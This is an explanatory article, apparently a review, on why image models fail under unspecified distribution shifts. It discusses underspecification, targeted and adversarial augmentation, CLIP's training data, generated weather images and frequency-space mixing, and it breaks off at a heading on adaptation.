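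AugMix did not improve accuracy on new shapes or poses. Accuracy on new shapes varied by about 2 points between training runs, so a fall of 0.2 points is weak evidence that augmentation reduced accuracy, though Zhao and colleagues attribute the small declines to it. They argue that AugMix did not help because these augmentations mostly change an image's appearance and leave the object's three-dimensional form unchanged.

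The benefit also depended on the model. AugMix improved MobileNetV3, a smaller network, by 3.2 points in unfamiliar weather, about half as much as it improved ResNet-50. Cameras and vehicles often need small networks because of limits on power and cost, so results from a large network may overstate how much augmentation will help in those devices.

The effect of a change also varied with the task. Weather caused the classifier's largest loss, but an object detector did worst in unfamiliar surroundings, where its mAP fell from 0.73 to 0.36. In unfamiliar weather, the detector's mAP was 0.51, and training on images with altered artistic styles raised it to 0.54.

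NeMo and AugMix protected against different groups of changes. NeMo, which estimates an object's pose using an explicit 3D representation, did better than a standard network on new poses and new shapes, scoring 51.7% on shapes against the network's 43.5%. It had no clear advantage in unfamiliar weather until Zhao and colleagues added AugMix, which raised its accuracy there from 49.8% to 56.7% without reducing its accuracy on shapes and poses.

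This matters on real roads, where bad weather and unusual objects can occur together. Unfamiliar weather alone lowered the ResNet-50 classifier's accuracy by 16 points, and an unfamiliar pose alone lowered it by 11. When both were unfamiliar, accuracy fell by 35 points to 49.8%. An overturned car in a snowstorm is therefore likely to be harder for such a classifier to recognize than separate tests on snow and overturned cars would suggest.

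## Why does augmentation fail for a change nobody specified?

Augmentation trains a model to ignore the changes that engineers apply to the training images, but it does little about other changes. If a feature is the same in every training image, models that would respond very differently to a change in that feature all fit the images equally well, so training has no basis for choosing the right one. In one experiment, randomising the right features raised accuracy at an unfamiliar hospital from 65.2% to 90.5%, but someone first had to know which features to randomise.

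### A setting that never varies

A toy model can illustrate the problem. Suppose a camera has a sensor setting s, and the correct output for some object is 2 whatever the setting. The model predicts

f(s) = v·s + b

and training chooses v and b. The developers took every training image with s = 1, so the model fits perfectly whenever v + b = 2. One solution is v = 0 and b = 2, which ignores the setting. Another is v = 3 and b = −1. Both predict 2 on every training image, but on a new camera with s = 2 the first still predicts 2 and the second predicts 5.

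Another million images with s = 1 would not distinguish the two solutions, and neither would a held-out test set from the same camera. Training doesn't tend towards the right one either. The usual method, gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts each parameter in the direction that reduces the error. When s = 1, the adjustments to v and b are always identical, so v − b keeps its starting value. If both start at zero, training ends at v = b = 1, and the model predicts 3 on the new camera. The penalty that developers often add on large parameters also favours v = b here.

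Now suppose an engineer can simulate the setting. She replaces each image with two copies, one with s = 0.5 and one with s = 1.5, and keeps the label. The average squared error becomes

(v + b − 2)² + 0.25v²

The second term is the variance of the output across the copies, and it is zero only if v = 0. Training therefore sets v = 0 and b = 2, and the model is right at every setting, including those the engineer never simulated.

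But the camera may have a second setting, q, which also equals 1 in every training image and which nobody thought to vary. The model is then v·s + w·q + b. The altered copies still force v to 0, but they constrain w and b only to sum to 2. A model with w = 3 and b = −1 passes every test that varies s alone, but its prediction rises from 2 to 5 when q changes from 1 to 2.

In the toy model, s and q have nothing in common, so varying one during training doesn't change the model's response to the other. Features in real networks overlap, so training a network to ignore one change can alter its response to another. This is presumably how AugMix improved accuracy in unfamiliar weather without simulating any weather.

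### Many models that fit equally well

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution.

They distinguish this failure from a more familiar one, in which a misleading clue does improve accuracy on the training distribution. One skin-lesion classifier relied on the ink that surgeons had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The most accurate model for those photographs had to use the ink, so better training on them could not have removed that reliance. In the toy model, by contrast, the correct solution fits the training images as well as any other.

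Epidemic forecasting has the same problem. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/T, where β is the rate of transmission and T is the number of days a person stays infectious. A β of 0.5 with a T of 4 gives the same early growth as a β of 0.35 with a T of 10. D'Amour and colleagues simulated an outbreak and fitted a model with these two parameters to its early stage. Two versions of the model matched the early cases equally well but predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart, and the forecast depended on the starting value of T in the fitting program.

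To see whether image classifiers behave this way, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which determines details such as the starting parameters. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on JFT-300M, a collection of about 300 million images. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets. The corruptions come from ImageNet-C and are at their highest severity.

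| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |

Accuracy varied more than 20 times as much between the ResNet-50s on pixelated images as on clean ones. A developer could not have picked the best copy in advance, because accuracy on clean images did not reliably predict accuracy on any of the corruptions. Pretraining greatly raised average accuracy, but on contrast changes the copies of BiT differed more than the ResNet-50s did.

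Copies with the same accuracy can also make different mistakes. The ResNet-50s were all about 26% accurate on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar kinds of object in varied settings and arrangements. Yet two of them typically gave different answers for 51% of the images, compared with 25% for ImageNet photographs of the same kinds of object.

Still, the differences between copies are small compared with the accuracy they all lose. Average accuracy was 56 points lower on pixelated images than on clean ones, and a lucky seed would have recovered only a few of those points. D'Amour and colleagues call their method conservative because changing the seed produces only some of the models that fit the data. Agreement between copies is therefore weak evidence that they are right. In the toy model, every run that starts near zero ends near v = b = 1, so all these runs make nearly the same wrong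 predictions for the new camera.

In the closest real parallel to the toy model, D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease, again changing only the random starting values, and tested them on a camera type that was not in the training data. AUC varied more between copies on the new camera than on the standard test set. Some extra variation was expected because the new-camera set had only 287 images, against 3,712 in the standard set, but a statistical test that allowed for this still found a difference (p = 0.007). Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration on each of the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the fifth, so a clinic that tested them on its existing cameras would have had no reason to prefer either.

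### Features worth keeping

The sensor setting in the toy model doesn't help predict the label, so a classifier can ignore it without losing accuracy. Real images also contain features that vary from place to place but are still informative. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (Gao, Sagawa and colleagues, 2023) therefore divides features by whether they vary between domains and by whether they predict the label in domains outside the training set. Its main example is iWildCam, a dataset of photographs from fixed wildlife cameras, in which each camera is a domain and the label is the species.

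| | Predicts the label in new domains | Does not predict it in new domains |
|---|---|---|
| Similar in every domain | Object features, such as the animal's body | Noise, such as which way the animal faces |
| Varies between domains | Robust features, such as savannah or forest | Spurious features, such as two trees or three |

Habitat helps identify a species, because wild elephants live in Kenya and not in Guatemala. It can also be necessary, since many of the animals are blurred, distant or half hidden in the images. But the exact number of trees in the background identifies the camera and has no lasting connection with the species.

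Gao and colleagues then define three types of augmentation by the features that each one replaces with random values, marked here with a prime:

- generic: (object, noise′, robust, spurious)
- domain-invariant: (object, noise, robust′, spurious′)
- targeted: (object, noise, robust, spurious′)

Mirroring an image is a generic augmentation that turns the animal around but leaves the same two trees beside it. Pasting the animal onto a random background is close to domain-invariant, because it removes both the trees and the habitat. A targeted augmentation would paste the animal only onto backgrounds from places where its species lives.

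### Too few domains to tell features apart

Spurious features are a danger because developers usually have few domains. Suppose the only training camera stands on a savannah next to a dead tree, and each feature is coded 1 if present and −1 if absent. The correct output is also 1 and depends only on the savannah. Both features predict it equally well in the training data, so a simple linear model gives each about half the weight. On a savannah with no dead tree, the two contributions cancel and the model predicts about 0. Thousands more photographs from the first camera would not correct the weights, but photographs from a second camera on a savannah with no dead tree would.

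Gao and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear regression. In their model, p features vary between domains, of which p_r are robust and the rest are spurious. The feature values have variance τ² across domains, and individual images show them with added noise of variance σ². The ratio γ² = τ²/σ² measures how distinct the domains are. The label depends on the object and on the domain's robust features, which have weights β_r. Training uses D domains with unlimited images from each.

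The theorems concern excess error, which is the average squared error in new domains beyond that of the best possible linear model. Let

K = τ²γ²‖β_r‖² / (1 + γ²)

Theorem 1 covers training without augmentation when there are fewer domains than varying features (D < p):

excess error ≥ K(1 − D/p)

D domains can differ from one another in at most D of the p possible independent directions, so the model learns nothing about how the label depends on the domain in the other p − D. Generic augmentation has the same lower bound, because mirroring a photograph doesn't show the model how images from a different camera would look.

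Theorem 2 covers targeted augmentation when D is large enough:

excess error ≤ K[1/D + 2(p_r + 2) log(4Dp_r) / (D(1 + γ²r)²)]

Here r is a number between 0 and 1, and D must exceed 2(p_r + 2) log(4Dp_r)/(1 − r)². The formula now depends on the number of robust features, p_r, instead of the total number of features, p, because the model no longer uses the spurious ones. The error shrinks roughly in proportion to log D / D.

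Under domain-invariant augmentation, the excess error is exactly K for any number of domains (Theorem 4). The augmentation removes information about the habitat along with the trees, and adding more cameras does not restore it.

A convenient yardstick for these errors is the part of the best model's own error that comes from noise in the features, τ²‖β_r‖²/(1 + γ²). Dividing Theorem 1's bound by it leaves

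γ²(1 − D/p)

In their simulations, Gao and colleagues set γ² to 10 and used 5 robust and 500 spurious features, so p is 505. With 50 training domains, the factor is 10 × (1 − 50/505), or about 9.0, so the unaugmented model's excess error is at least nine times the yardstick.

Targeted augmentation of all 500 spurious features would leave only five features that matter. Theorem 2 requires about 108 domains, so it does not apply with 50. With 200 domains, it bounds the excess error at about 0.6 times the yardstick, while Theorem 1 implies that the unaugmented model's excess error is at least 6.0 times the yardstick. In the simulations, targeted augmentation also did much better at numbers of domains that the theorems' guarantees do not cover.

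When an engineer randomises only some of the spurious features, Theorem 1 can be applied to the features that remain, though Gao and colleagues do not work out this case. Suppose the augmentation covers 300 of the 500 spurious features. The model learns to ignore those 300, which leaves p = 205, and with 50 domains the factor is 10 × (1 − 50/205), or about 7.6. Covering 60% of the spurious features has lowered the guaranteed error by only about 16%. With 200 domains, the same gap in coverage would matter less, because the training domains would then differ in almost as many directions as there are features left. Incomplete augmentation is therefore a much bigger problem for a hospital group with three sites than for a conservation agency with hundreds of cameras.

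These numbers illustrate a mechanism but do not predict the error of any real network. Photographs are not lists of independent features, and nobody can count p for a set of microscope slides. The theorems also assume unlimited images. When Gao and colleagues simulated only 5,000 images in total, generic augmentation did reduce the error in new domains, because it stopped the model from memorising individual examples.

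### Slides, wildlife and birdsong

Gao and colleagues tested the idea on three datasets. They used stain jitter on the Camelyon17 lymph-node slides. For iWildCam, they cut out each animal and pasted it onto an empty photograph from a camera that had also recorded that species. For BirdCalls, a set of sound recordings converted into images, they pasted each call onto background noise from the same region and varied the colours to imitate different microphone settings.

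The table shows results on unfamiliar hospitals, cameras and microphones. RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen standard alterations, was the best generic method on the first two datasets. Random frequency filters were the best on BirdCalls. LISA blends images from different domains that have the same label. DeepCORAL and IRM are training algorithms designed to make a model work the same way in every domain.

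| Training | Camelyon17, accuracy | iWildCam, F1 | BirdCalls, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 65.2% | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| Best generic augmentation | 75.3% | 33.3% | 31.8% |
| LISA | 73.6% | 29.6% | 29.4% |
| DeepCORAL | 62.3% | 30.3% | 27.7% |
| IRM | 62.4% | 27.8% | 28.3% |
| Targeted augmentation | 90.5% | 36.5% | 37.8% |

Targeted augmentation had the highest score on all three datasets. Compared with no augmentation, it gained 25 points on Camelyon17, which has three training hospitals, 10 on BirdCalls, which has nine microphones, and 6 on iWildCam, which has 243 cameras. The gain was larger when there were fewer domains, as the theory predicts, but the tasks and scores differ too much for three datasets to confirm it.

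DeepCORAL and IRM are designed to cope with new domains, but in most cases they did no better than ordinary training. This fits the argument that some of what varies between domains is worth keeping. In Camelyon17, for example, nearly half of the patients at one training hospital had a later stage of breast cancer than most patients at the other two, and the stage affects what the tumours look like. A method that removes every difference between the hospitals may therefore remove some of what identifies a tumour.

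To test whether keeping the habitat mattered, Gao and colleagues also pasted animals onto backgrounds from any camera. F1 fell to 34.7%, from 36.5% when backgrounds were chosen by species. Mixing bird calls with noise from any region lowered F1 from 37.8% to 33.7%. Both versions were still much better than no augmentation, so more than half of the benefit came simply from randomising the background. Choosing animal backgrounds from the same country gave 36.7%, almost the same as choosing them by species, which suggests that the species rule preserves habitat.

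The gains were smaller for CLIP, the large model trained on captioned images. Targeted augmentation raised its F1 on iWildCam from 43.5% to 45.5% and its accuracy on Camelyon17 from 96.0% to 97.1%, which still removed more than a quarter of the Camelyon17 errors. But CLIP scored higher on both datasets without targeted augmentation than the smaller networks did with it. CLIP differs from those networks in both size and training data, so it is unclear from this comparison which was responsible.

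Adding a second kind of augmentation can make a model less successful in unfamiliar conditions, which is a reason for caution about varying as much as possible when the spurious features are unknown. *How (and How Not) to Use Data Augmentation in VLA Post-Training* (2026) tests augmentation on two robot-control models that work from camera images and instructions. For one of them, π0.5, average success in unfamiliar conditions was 73.9% without augmentation, 81.7% with random overlays on the image and 78.9% with small random shifts of the frame. Using both gave 75.9%, worse than either alone. For the other model, GR00T N1.5, shifts alone raised success from 66.0% to 76.0%, and adding overlays cut this to 69.0%.

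The shifts helped most with geometric changes, which they resemble. When the camera's viewpoint changed, the shifts raised success by 12 points for π0.5 and 19 for GR00T N1.5.

### Changes from outside the population

Gao and colleagues' theorems assume that new domains come from the same population as the training domains. A sixth Dutch hospital fits this assumption fairly well, since its stains will probably fall within the range that hospitals already produce. The assumption may fail for a scanner with a new type of sensor, or for wildfire smoke over a city whose cameras have never recorded any.

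Such a factor is not among the theory's p features because it takes the same value in every domain a developer could have sampled, so collecting more domains from that population cannot reveal it. With enough cameras, even Gao and colleagues' unaugmented model approaches the best possible one, but the toy model learns nothing about q from images in which q = 1, no matter how many it sees. The theorems therefore explain why a model can fail on familiar kinds of variety, and they probably understate the difficulty of an entirely new kind.

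A feature's robustness also depends on the population. Gao and colleagues reasonably regard an elephant in Guatemala as too unlikely to plan for. But if a species spreads into a new habitat, a model that relies on habitat would be most likely to miss the first arrivals, which may be the animals ecologists most want to find.

### Training against the worst case

The main reply is that developers need not name each change if they train against the worst ones a program can find. Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, propose choosing the parameters θ to solve

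minimise over θ the maximum, over all P with dist(P, P₀) ≤ ρ, of E_P[ℓ(θ; (x, y))]

P₀ is the training distribution and ℓ is the loss. The inner step finds the distribution P within distance ρ of P₀ on which the model's average loss is highest, and the outer step trains the model to reduce that loss. If the real shift lies within that distance, the model's average loss after the shift cannot exceed this worst-case loss.

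This would help with the toy model's sensor setting, s. Let u be 1 for a car and −1 for an empty road, and let the correct output be u. The model predicts a·u + v·s + b, and the search may move the point (u, s) by a distance of up to ρ. If the model fits the training images exactly, the largest error the search can cause is ρ√(a² + v²). Any reliance on s increases this error, so training pushes v towards zero, even though nobody specified that the sensor setting might change.

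Unlike this linear model, a network can perform well near its training images and poorly further away, so the search has to reach as far as the real shift. Suppose the new camera has s = 4, which is 3 units from the training value. A car and an empty road are only 2 units apart, so a search with a radius of 3 can turn a car into an empty road and keep the label "car". The best the model can then do is ignore u, the one feature it needs. The developer can avoid this by rescaling the distance so that a long move in s counts for less than a short move in u, but this requires deciding in advance that s is irrelevant and u is relevant.

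Volpi and colleagues make this decision with the network's own features. If g(x) is the output of the last hidden layer, the cost of changing one labelled image into another is

c = ½‖g(x) − g(x′)‖², or infinity if the labels differ

The method measures distance between images by their features because images with similar features often show similar content even when their pixels differ, as with a grey photograph and a coloured version of it. In the paper's experiments on handwritten digits, this worked better on unfamiliar domains than comparing pixels.

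However, the features come from a network trained on the original images. If an unfamiliar sensor changes those features a great deal, the method treats the change as a distant shift and may never search that far, even if a person would barely notice the difference. Mintun and colleagues also measured distances between a network's features, and found that these distances predicted errors from brightness changes poorly. The infinite cost prevents the method from changing an image's label, but the method never checks whether that label still fits the altered image.

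In practice, the program does not search whole distributions. It alters each image x, with label y, to maximise

ℓ(θ; (x′, y)) − λc

where a smaller penalty λ allows larger changes. It adds the altered images to the training set, trains the network further and can then repeat the process. Volpi and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the coming shift is unknown beforehand and that λ "cannot be properly cross-validated", since tuning it would require images from the unknown domain. For digits, they trained seven models with penalties from 1 down to one millionth and used whichever was most confident about each image. A wrong model can be very confident under distribution shift, so this is a fragile way to choose.

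Training with the method on 10,000 digits from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten numerals, improved the network's accuracy on three very different sets, including photographs of house numbers, at every penalty tested. It reduced accuracy on USPS, another handwritten set that closely resembles MNIST. Volpi and colleagues attribute this drop to the method's search for hard cases, which passes over domains close to the original. A developer who expects only a small change could therefore lose accuracy by using the method.

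They also tested segmentation on simulated streets. They trained each network on one combination of location and condition, such as a highway in fog, and tested it on other locations in five conditions. Worst-case training usually helped, most consistently for networks trained on night scenes, probably because ordinary training had fitted them closely to dark images. They set λ to 1 throughout and describe this value as arbitrary.

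Later methods change the limit on the search but still need one. *Out-of-Domain Generalization from a Single Source* (2021) argues that limiting feature distance keeps the altered images too close to the originals, and adds a second network that encourages larger changes. *AdvST* (2023) searches over combinations of meaningful image transformations and also limits how far they can move an image's features. It assigns an infinite penalty to any transformed image that no longer matches its original label. This rule is right, but applying it to an unforeseen change requires knowing whether the change affects the label.

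## Can broader or generated training data cover what designers leave out?

Broader training data makes vision models more accurate under many shifts, mainly when it includes examples of the new condition. In one experiment, a model trained only on photographs recognised 18% of drawings and paintings, while models trained on sets of the same size that included such pictures recognised about 40%. Generated images and automatic mixing can add variety with little effort, but someone still has to supply a prompt or example images.

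### Robustness beyond ordinary accuracy

A training method can raise a model's effective robustness, its accuracy under a shift beyond what its ordinary accuracy predicts, and still make the model worse. Taori and colleagues therefore also measure relative robustness, which is the change in accuracy on the shifted images:

τ = acc_shifted(with the method) − acc_shifted(without it)

For example, one test of classifiers used the hardest of several nearly identical video frames. Networks trained to resist adversarial perturbations had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points but a relative robustness of −8.5 points. These networks lost less accuracy between frames, but their accuracy was lower to begin with.

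Training on more varied data was the only approach that improved effective robustness on several natural shifts, and the gains were small. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of the usual 1,000 gained 2.1 points, and several trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5. One trained on JFT-300M's 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.2 points, so more images alone were not enough.

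CLIP produced much larger gains in 2021. It learned from captions, so it can classify a photograph by comparing it with short descriptions such as "a photo of a dog", without training on ImageNet. According to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), CLIP models shrank the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under shift by up to 75%. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) also reports that CLIP's average accuracy was well above the usual trend on five image sets that include sketches, paintings and objects in unusual positions.

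The 2021 CLIP paper suggests that a model never trained on ImageNet cannot learn patterns that hold only in that dataset. But CLIP would also do well if its training images, collected from the web, already included many sketches and oddly placed objects.

### Removing near-copies, then a whole style

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, using LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images. About 3.1% of the test sketches had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP correctly classified up to 69% of the sketches with near-duplicates but only 35% of those with no close match.

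The team then removed the closest matches. For each test sketch, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION image that was even more similar to the sketch. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million training images. A CLIP model trained on the rest scored 44.8% on the sketches, down from 50.2%. An ImageNet model with the same accuracy on ordinary images would be expected to score only about 14%, so near-copies explained little of CLIP's advantage.

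However, this procedure removed only sketches that resembled a test image. If the test image was a sketch of a dog, sketches of cats could remain. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) therefore trained classifiers to separate photographs from "renditions", such as drawings, paintings and clip art. They found that more than ten million renditions remained after a similar but broader removal in the 2023 study.

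They then trained CLIP models on 57 million images each and tested them on photographs and renditions, after removing misfiled images from the test sets.

| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

The classifiers were strict and also discarded many ambiguous images, such as collages. Their removal can't explain the low score on renditions, because the mixed set excluded them too. Using more photographs didn't solve the problem. On most rendition tests, models trained on 4 million to 57 million photographs were about 0.4 times as accurate as models trained on the same number of random web images.

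The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. CLIP needed sketches in its training data, but not a near-copy of each test sketch. One possible explanation, which the 2023 paper leaves open, is that a model can combine what it learns from photographs of dogs and sketches of cats to recognise a sketch of a dog. If weather works the same way, developers would need some snow in the training data, but not every type of vehicle in snow. Neither study tested weather or cameras. According to the 2024 paper, its result should extend to other domains, though some would be harder to separate than photographs and drawings.

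Broad data still helped in two ways. CLIP trained only on photographs had as much effective robustness on unusual photographs as CLIP trained on all the data. Models trained on more photographs also needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions, so a large general collection may make each example of a rare condition more useful.

### Distortions unlikely to be on the web

Blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures are common on the web, so ImageNet-C no longer tests many large models on unfamiliar corruptions. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) designed six less familiar distortions for *LAION-C*, including rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, breaking it into bent vertical lines and covering it with stickers. Photo mosaics also exist online, so the distortions are rare but not necessarily new to these models.

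The team tested 58 models on 16 broad object categories. They also took one large model, already trained on about two billion web images, and trained it on the exact distortions to check that the distorted pictures still contained enough information to classify.

| Distortion | Before training on the distortions | After |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 99.2% |
| Checkerboard of light and dark squares | 88.2% | 97.8% |
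| Digital glitches | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Overlaid geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Bent vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |

The gains show that much of the original loss came from unfamiliarity rather than missing information. For example, accuracy on images with vertical lines rose by 42 points once the model was trained on similar images. In the drone study, by contrast, the heaviest simulated fog did remove information, since it erased most of the drones.

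The scores before this extra training are also evidence against the view that large models only recognise what they have seen. Guessing among 16 categories would give about 6%, while the model scored between 25% and 88%, depending on the distortion. The best models matched the best of 19 human observers on three distortions and clearly beat them on the other three. But the model's scores varied so widely that a developer who doesn't know what the next change will look like can't tell which score to expect.

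### Large models in real bad weather

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, are one way to bring broad training to driving. *ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested them on real roads in rain, sleet, snow and fog. One task was to judge whether a camera, laser scanner or radar could observe an object fully, partly or not at all.

The team also trained an existing model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, first on data from normal weather, by day and night, and then on data from bad weather. The table shows its accuracy on this task.

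| Training | Normal | Rain | Sleet | Snow | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 41.6% | 39.1% | 42.2% | 44.1% | 34.8% |
| After normal weather | 65.4% | 60.4% | 38.4% | 37.1% | 53.5% |
| After bad weather as well | 68.0% | 64.7% | 66.7% | 63.5% | 65.8% |

Training on normal weather also helped in rain and fog, but it made the model worse in sleet and snow. Specialising a broadly trained model on a narrow dataset can therefore remove some of its breadth. Adding bad weather to the training data then raised accuracy in snow by 26 points. The training method changed at the same time, from imitating worked answers to earning rewards for correct ones. But accuracy in normal weather rose by less than 3 points, so the new method probably explains little of the gain in snow.

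Some of the gain may come from learning which answers are common in snow. GPT-5 scored higher in snow (48%) than in normal weather (40%), so the questions evidently differ between conditions. The improvement also carried over poorly to other data. On real rainy images from another driving dataset, the fully trained model scored 54.3% using only the camera, compared with 55.9% for the original model. When both models also used a laser scanner, the fully trained one scored slightly higher.

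A test of driving decisions has a similar problem. In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026) asked six openly available models yes-or-no questions about 108 photographs from BDD100K, such as whether the driver should turn on the headlights. All six scored higher on night photographs than on clear-day ones. Moondream, the smallest model, scored 37% on clear days and 80% at night.

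The better results at night don't show that the models see better in the dark. Moondream tended to answer yes, which helps wherever yes is usually right. But SmolVLM, which tended to answer no, also did better at night, so the night questions may have been easier. A model can answer questions about headlights correctly just by noticing that it is dark, without finding a pedestrian. The night set had only 17 photographs. The models also gave confident driving advice when the researchers replaced the photograph with a blank image.

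Segmentation is a better test of sight because the model must find the road and the people on it. *ICM* (2026) starts from DINOv3, a large model that learned from images without human labels, and adapts it from clear European streets to ACDC's bad weather. It beats earlier methods by more than 1.9 points of mIoU. But this kind of adaptation uses unlabelled images of the bad weather, so the result shows that broad pretraining can be useful alongside examples of the condition, not that it can replace them.

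### Generating the missing weather

If real snow is scarce, a developer can ask an image generator for some. Most current generators use diffusion. During training, a program adds random noise to captioned images, and a network learns to remove the noise with the caption as a guide. To put snow into an existing photograph x, the program adds only part of the noise:

x_noisy = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε

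Here ε is random noise and a is between 0 and 1. The network then removes the noise, guided by a prompt such as "a street in heavy snow". Many generators apply the same process to a compressed version of the image.

At a = 0.81, the photograph keeps 90% of its strength, so the street stays in place but the generator can add little snow. At a = 0.04, the photograph keeps only 20%, so the generator can redraw nearly everything, but it may move or omit a car, which would make the original box wrong. The fog equation avoids this problem because it never moves anything.

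A driving world model extends the idea to video. It predicts how a scene will change, usually in response to the car's own movements, so developers can see how their software would behave on a simulated flooded street. Waymo and Nvidia both promote world models for creating rare or dangerous conditions. To find out whether generated images help a detector, researchers have to train it with and without them, then test both versions on real ones. Realism is a poor substitute for this test, since people strongly preferred Mohamed and Huang's newer simulated fog but it made their detectors no better.

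In *t-RAIN*, Marathe and Prabhu took a Faster R-CNN detector trained on ordinary photographs and trained it further on images that DALL-E 2, an early diffusion model, had generated from prompts for 16 kinds of weather and season. They then tested it on DAWN's real photographs of bad weather, measuring average precision on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Object | Before generated images | After generated images |
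|---|---|---|
| Cars | 69.1 | 68.1 |
| People | 70.3 | 54.3 |
| Buses | 38.6 | 27.5 |
| Trucks | 30.5 | 35.0 |
| Average of the four | 52.2 | 46.2 |

Two smaller detectors also got worse on average, though all three detectors improved on trucks. The main detector's score on the generated images rose from 22.8 to 45.4, so a developer who tested only on generated weather would have reported a large improvement.

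The loss does not prove that generated images are harmful when mixed with real ones, because the detector's further training used only generated images. It stopped detecting motorbikes and bicycles entirely because those images had no labels for them. DALL-E 2 is also far behind current generators. Marathe and Prabhu note that its privacy safeguards distorted the people in its images, which may explain much of the loss on pedestrians.

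Generated images were more successful on a simpler task, identifying the type of weather in a photograph. Adding them to a small training set raised average accuracy across ten classifiers by 2.1 points on a balanced test set and 4.4 points on one dominated by fog. Accuracy fell by 0.8 points on a test set dominated by rain, a result the paper's abstract omits.

Their results also suggest that generated weather can be difficult in different ways from real weather. When detecting real pedestrians, the original detector scored highest in snow (82.7) and lowest in dust (59.7). On generated images, it scored lowest in snow (22.3) and reached 60.9 in dust. DALL-E 2's distortion of people could explain a lower score overall, but it would explain why snow went from the easiest condition to the hardest only if the distortion was worse in snow.

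Someone also has to choose the prompts. A list of 16 conditions is broader than a set of fog densities, but a developer who never thinks of wildfire smoke won't include it. A language model could generate thousands more prompts, which would help with conditions that people have described but the developer has overlooked. The image generator must also be able to depict each condition accurately. It may have been trained on phone photographs of smoke, whose colours the phone's software has already corrected, and so poorly reproduce how smoke appears in images from a car's camera.

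### Mixing images automatically

Developers can also take the variation directly from images of other domains, without specifying how the domains differ. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) do this with Frequency-Pixel Connect, a method described in *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces*.

Each of the wave patterns that make up an image has an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which fixes where its light and dark bands fall. Phase carries most of the information about outlines, while amplitude carries much of the overall colour and contrast. The method alters image x₁ using image x₂ in three steps:

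1. **Mix the amplitudes.** In a randomly chosen block of frequencies, the program computes A_new = (1 − λ)A₁ + λA₂. It combines the result with the phase of x₁ to make an image x_f.
2. **Blend the pixels.** It computes x_p = (1 − λ₁)x₁ + λ₁x₂, which restores some fine detail of x₁ but also adds a faint copy of x₂.
3. **Combine the results.** The final image is (1 − λ₂)x_f + λ₂x_p, with the label of x₁.

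Suppose x₁ is a day photograph with an average brightness of 0.6 and x₂ is a night photograph with an average brightness of 0.1. If the block includes the lowest frequency, a λ of 0.5 gives x_f an average brightness of 0.35. The street keeps its shape but becomes darker. The method doesn't compute where a street lamp's light would fall in x₁, so it imitates a change of stain or sensor more naturally than a change from day to night.

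The table shows results on unfamiliar domains. Galaxy10 contains galaxy images from two telescopes.

| Dataset | No mixing | Pixels only | Frequencies only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, accuracy | 91.4% | 69.8% | 95.3% | 96.3% |
| iWildCam, F1 | 31.2% | 29.1% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| BirdCalls, F1 | 30.1% | 32.4% | 35.1% | 38.3% |
| Galaxy10, accuracy | 49.5% | 50.5% | 58.5% | 62.3% |

Mixing frequencies helped on all four datasets. Blending pixels alone lowered accuracy on Camelyon17 by almost 22 points, probably because it laid the cells of one patch over those of another.

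On Camelyon17, Wang and colleagues' network scored 91.4% before any mixing, while Gao and colleagues' network scored 65.2% without augmentation. Wang and colleagues had first pretrained their network on unlabelled images that included the new hospital's slides, which probably accounts for most of the difference. On iWildCam, the method scored 36.3%, no better than the 36.5% that Gao and colleagues got by pasting animals onto suitable backgrounds. Automatic mixing can therefore save a developer the work of identifying the spurious features, but it needs images from the new domain.

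The method learns only part of its augmentation, because the developers set the mixing ratios, λ₁ and λ₂, by hand and leave learning them to future work. In their tests on Galaxy10 and BirdCalls, changing these ratios hardly affected accuracy in familiar domains but clearly affected it in unfamiliar ones. A developer therefore could not find good ratios by testing on familiar images. Volpi and colleagues had much the same difficulty with their penalty λ.

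A pathology scanner that goes on sale next year would be a hard case for all of these approaches. No existing collection contains its images, and pathology foundation models still encode differences between the hospitals in their training data. Without examples, a generator could produce only a guess at the new scanner's output. Frequency mixing could use the scanner's images without labels, but only after a hospital had installed it and scanned some slides. Until then, the developer would be relying on the new images being similar enough to some of the training data.

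## Can a system adapt to an unknown shift, or at least notice it?

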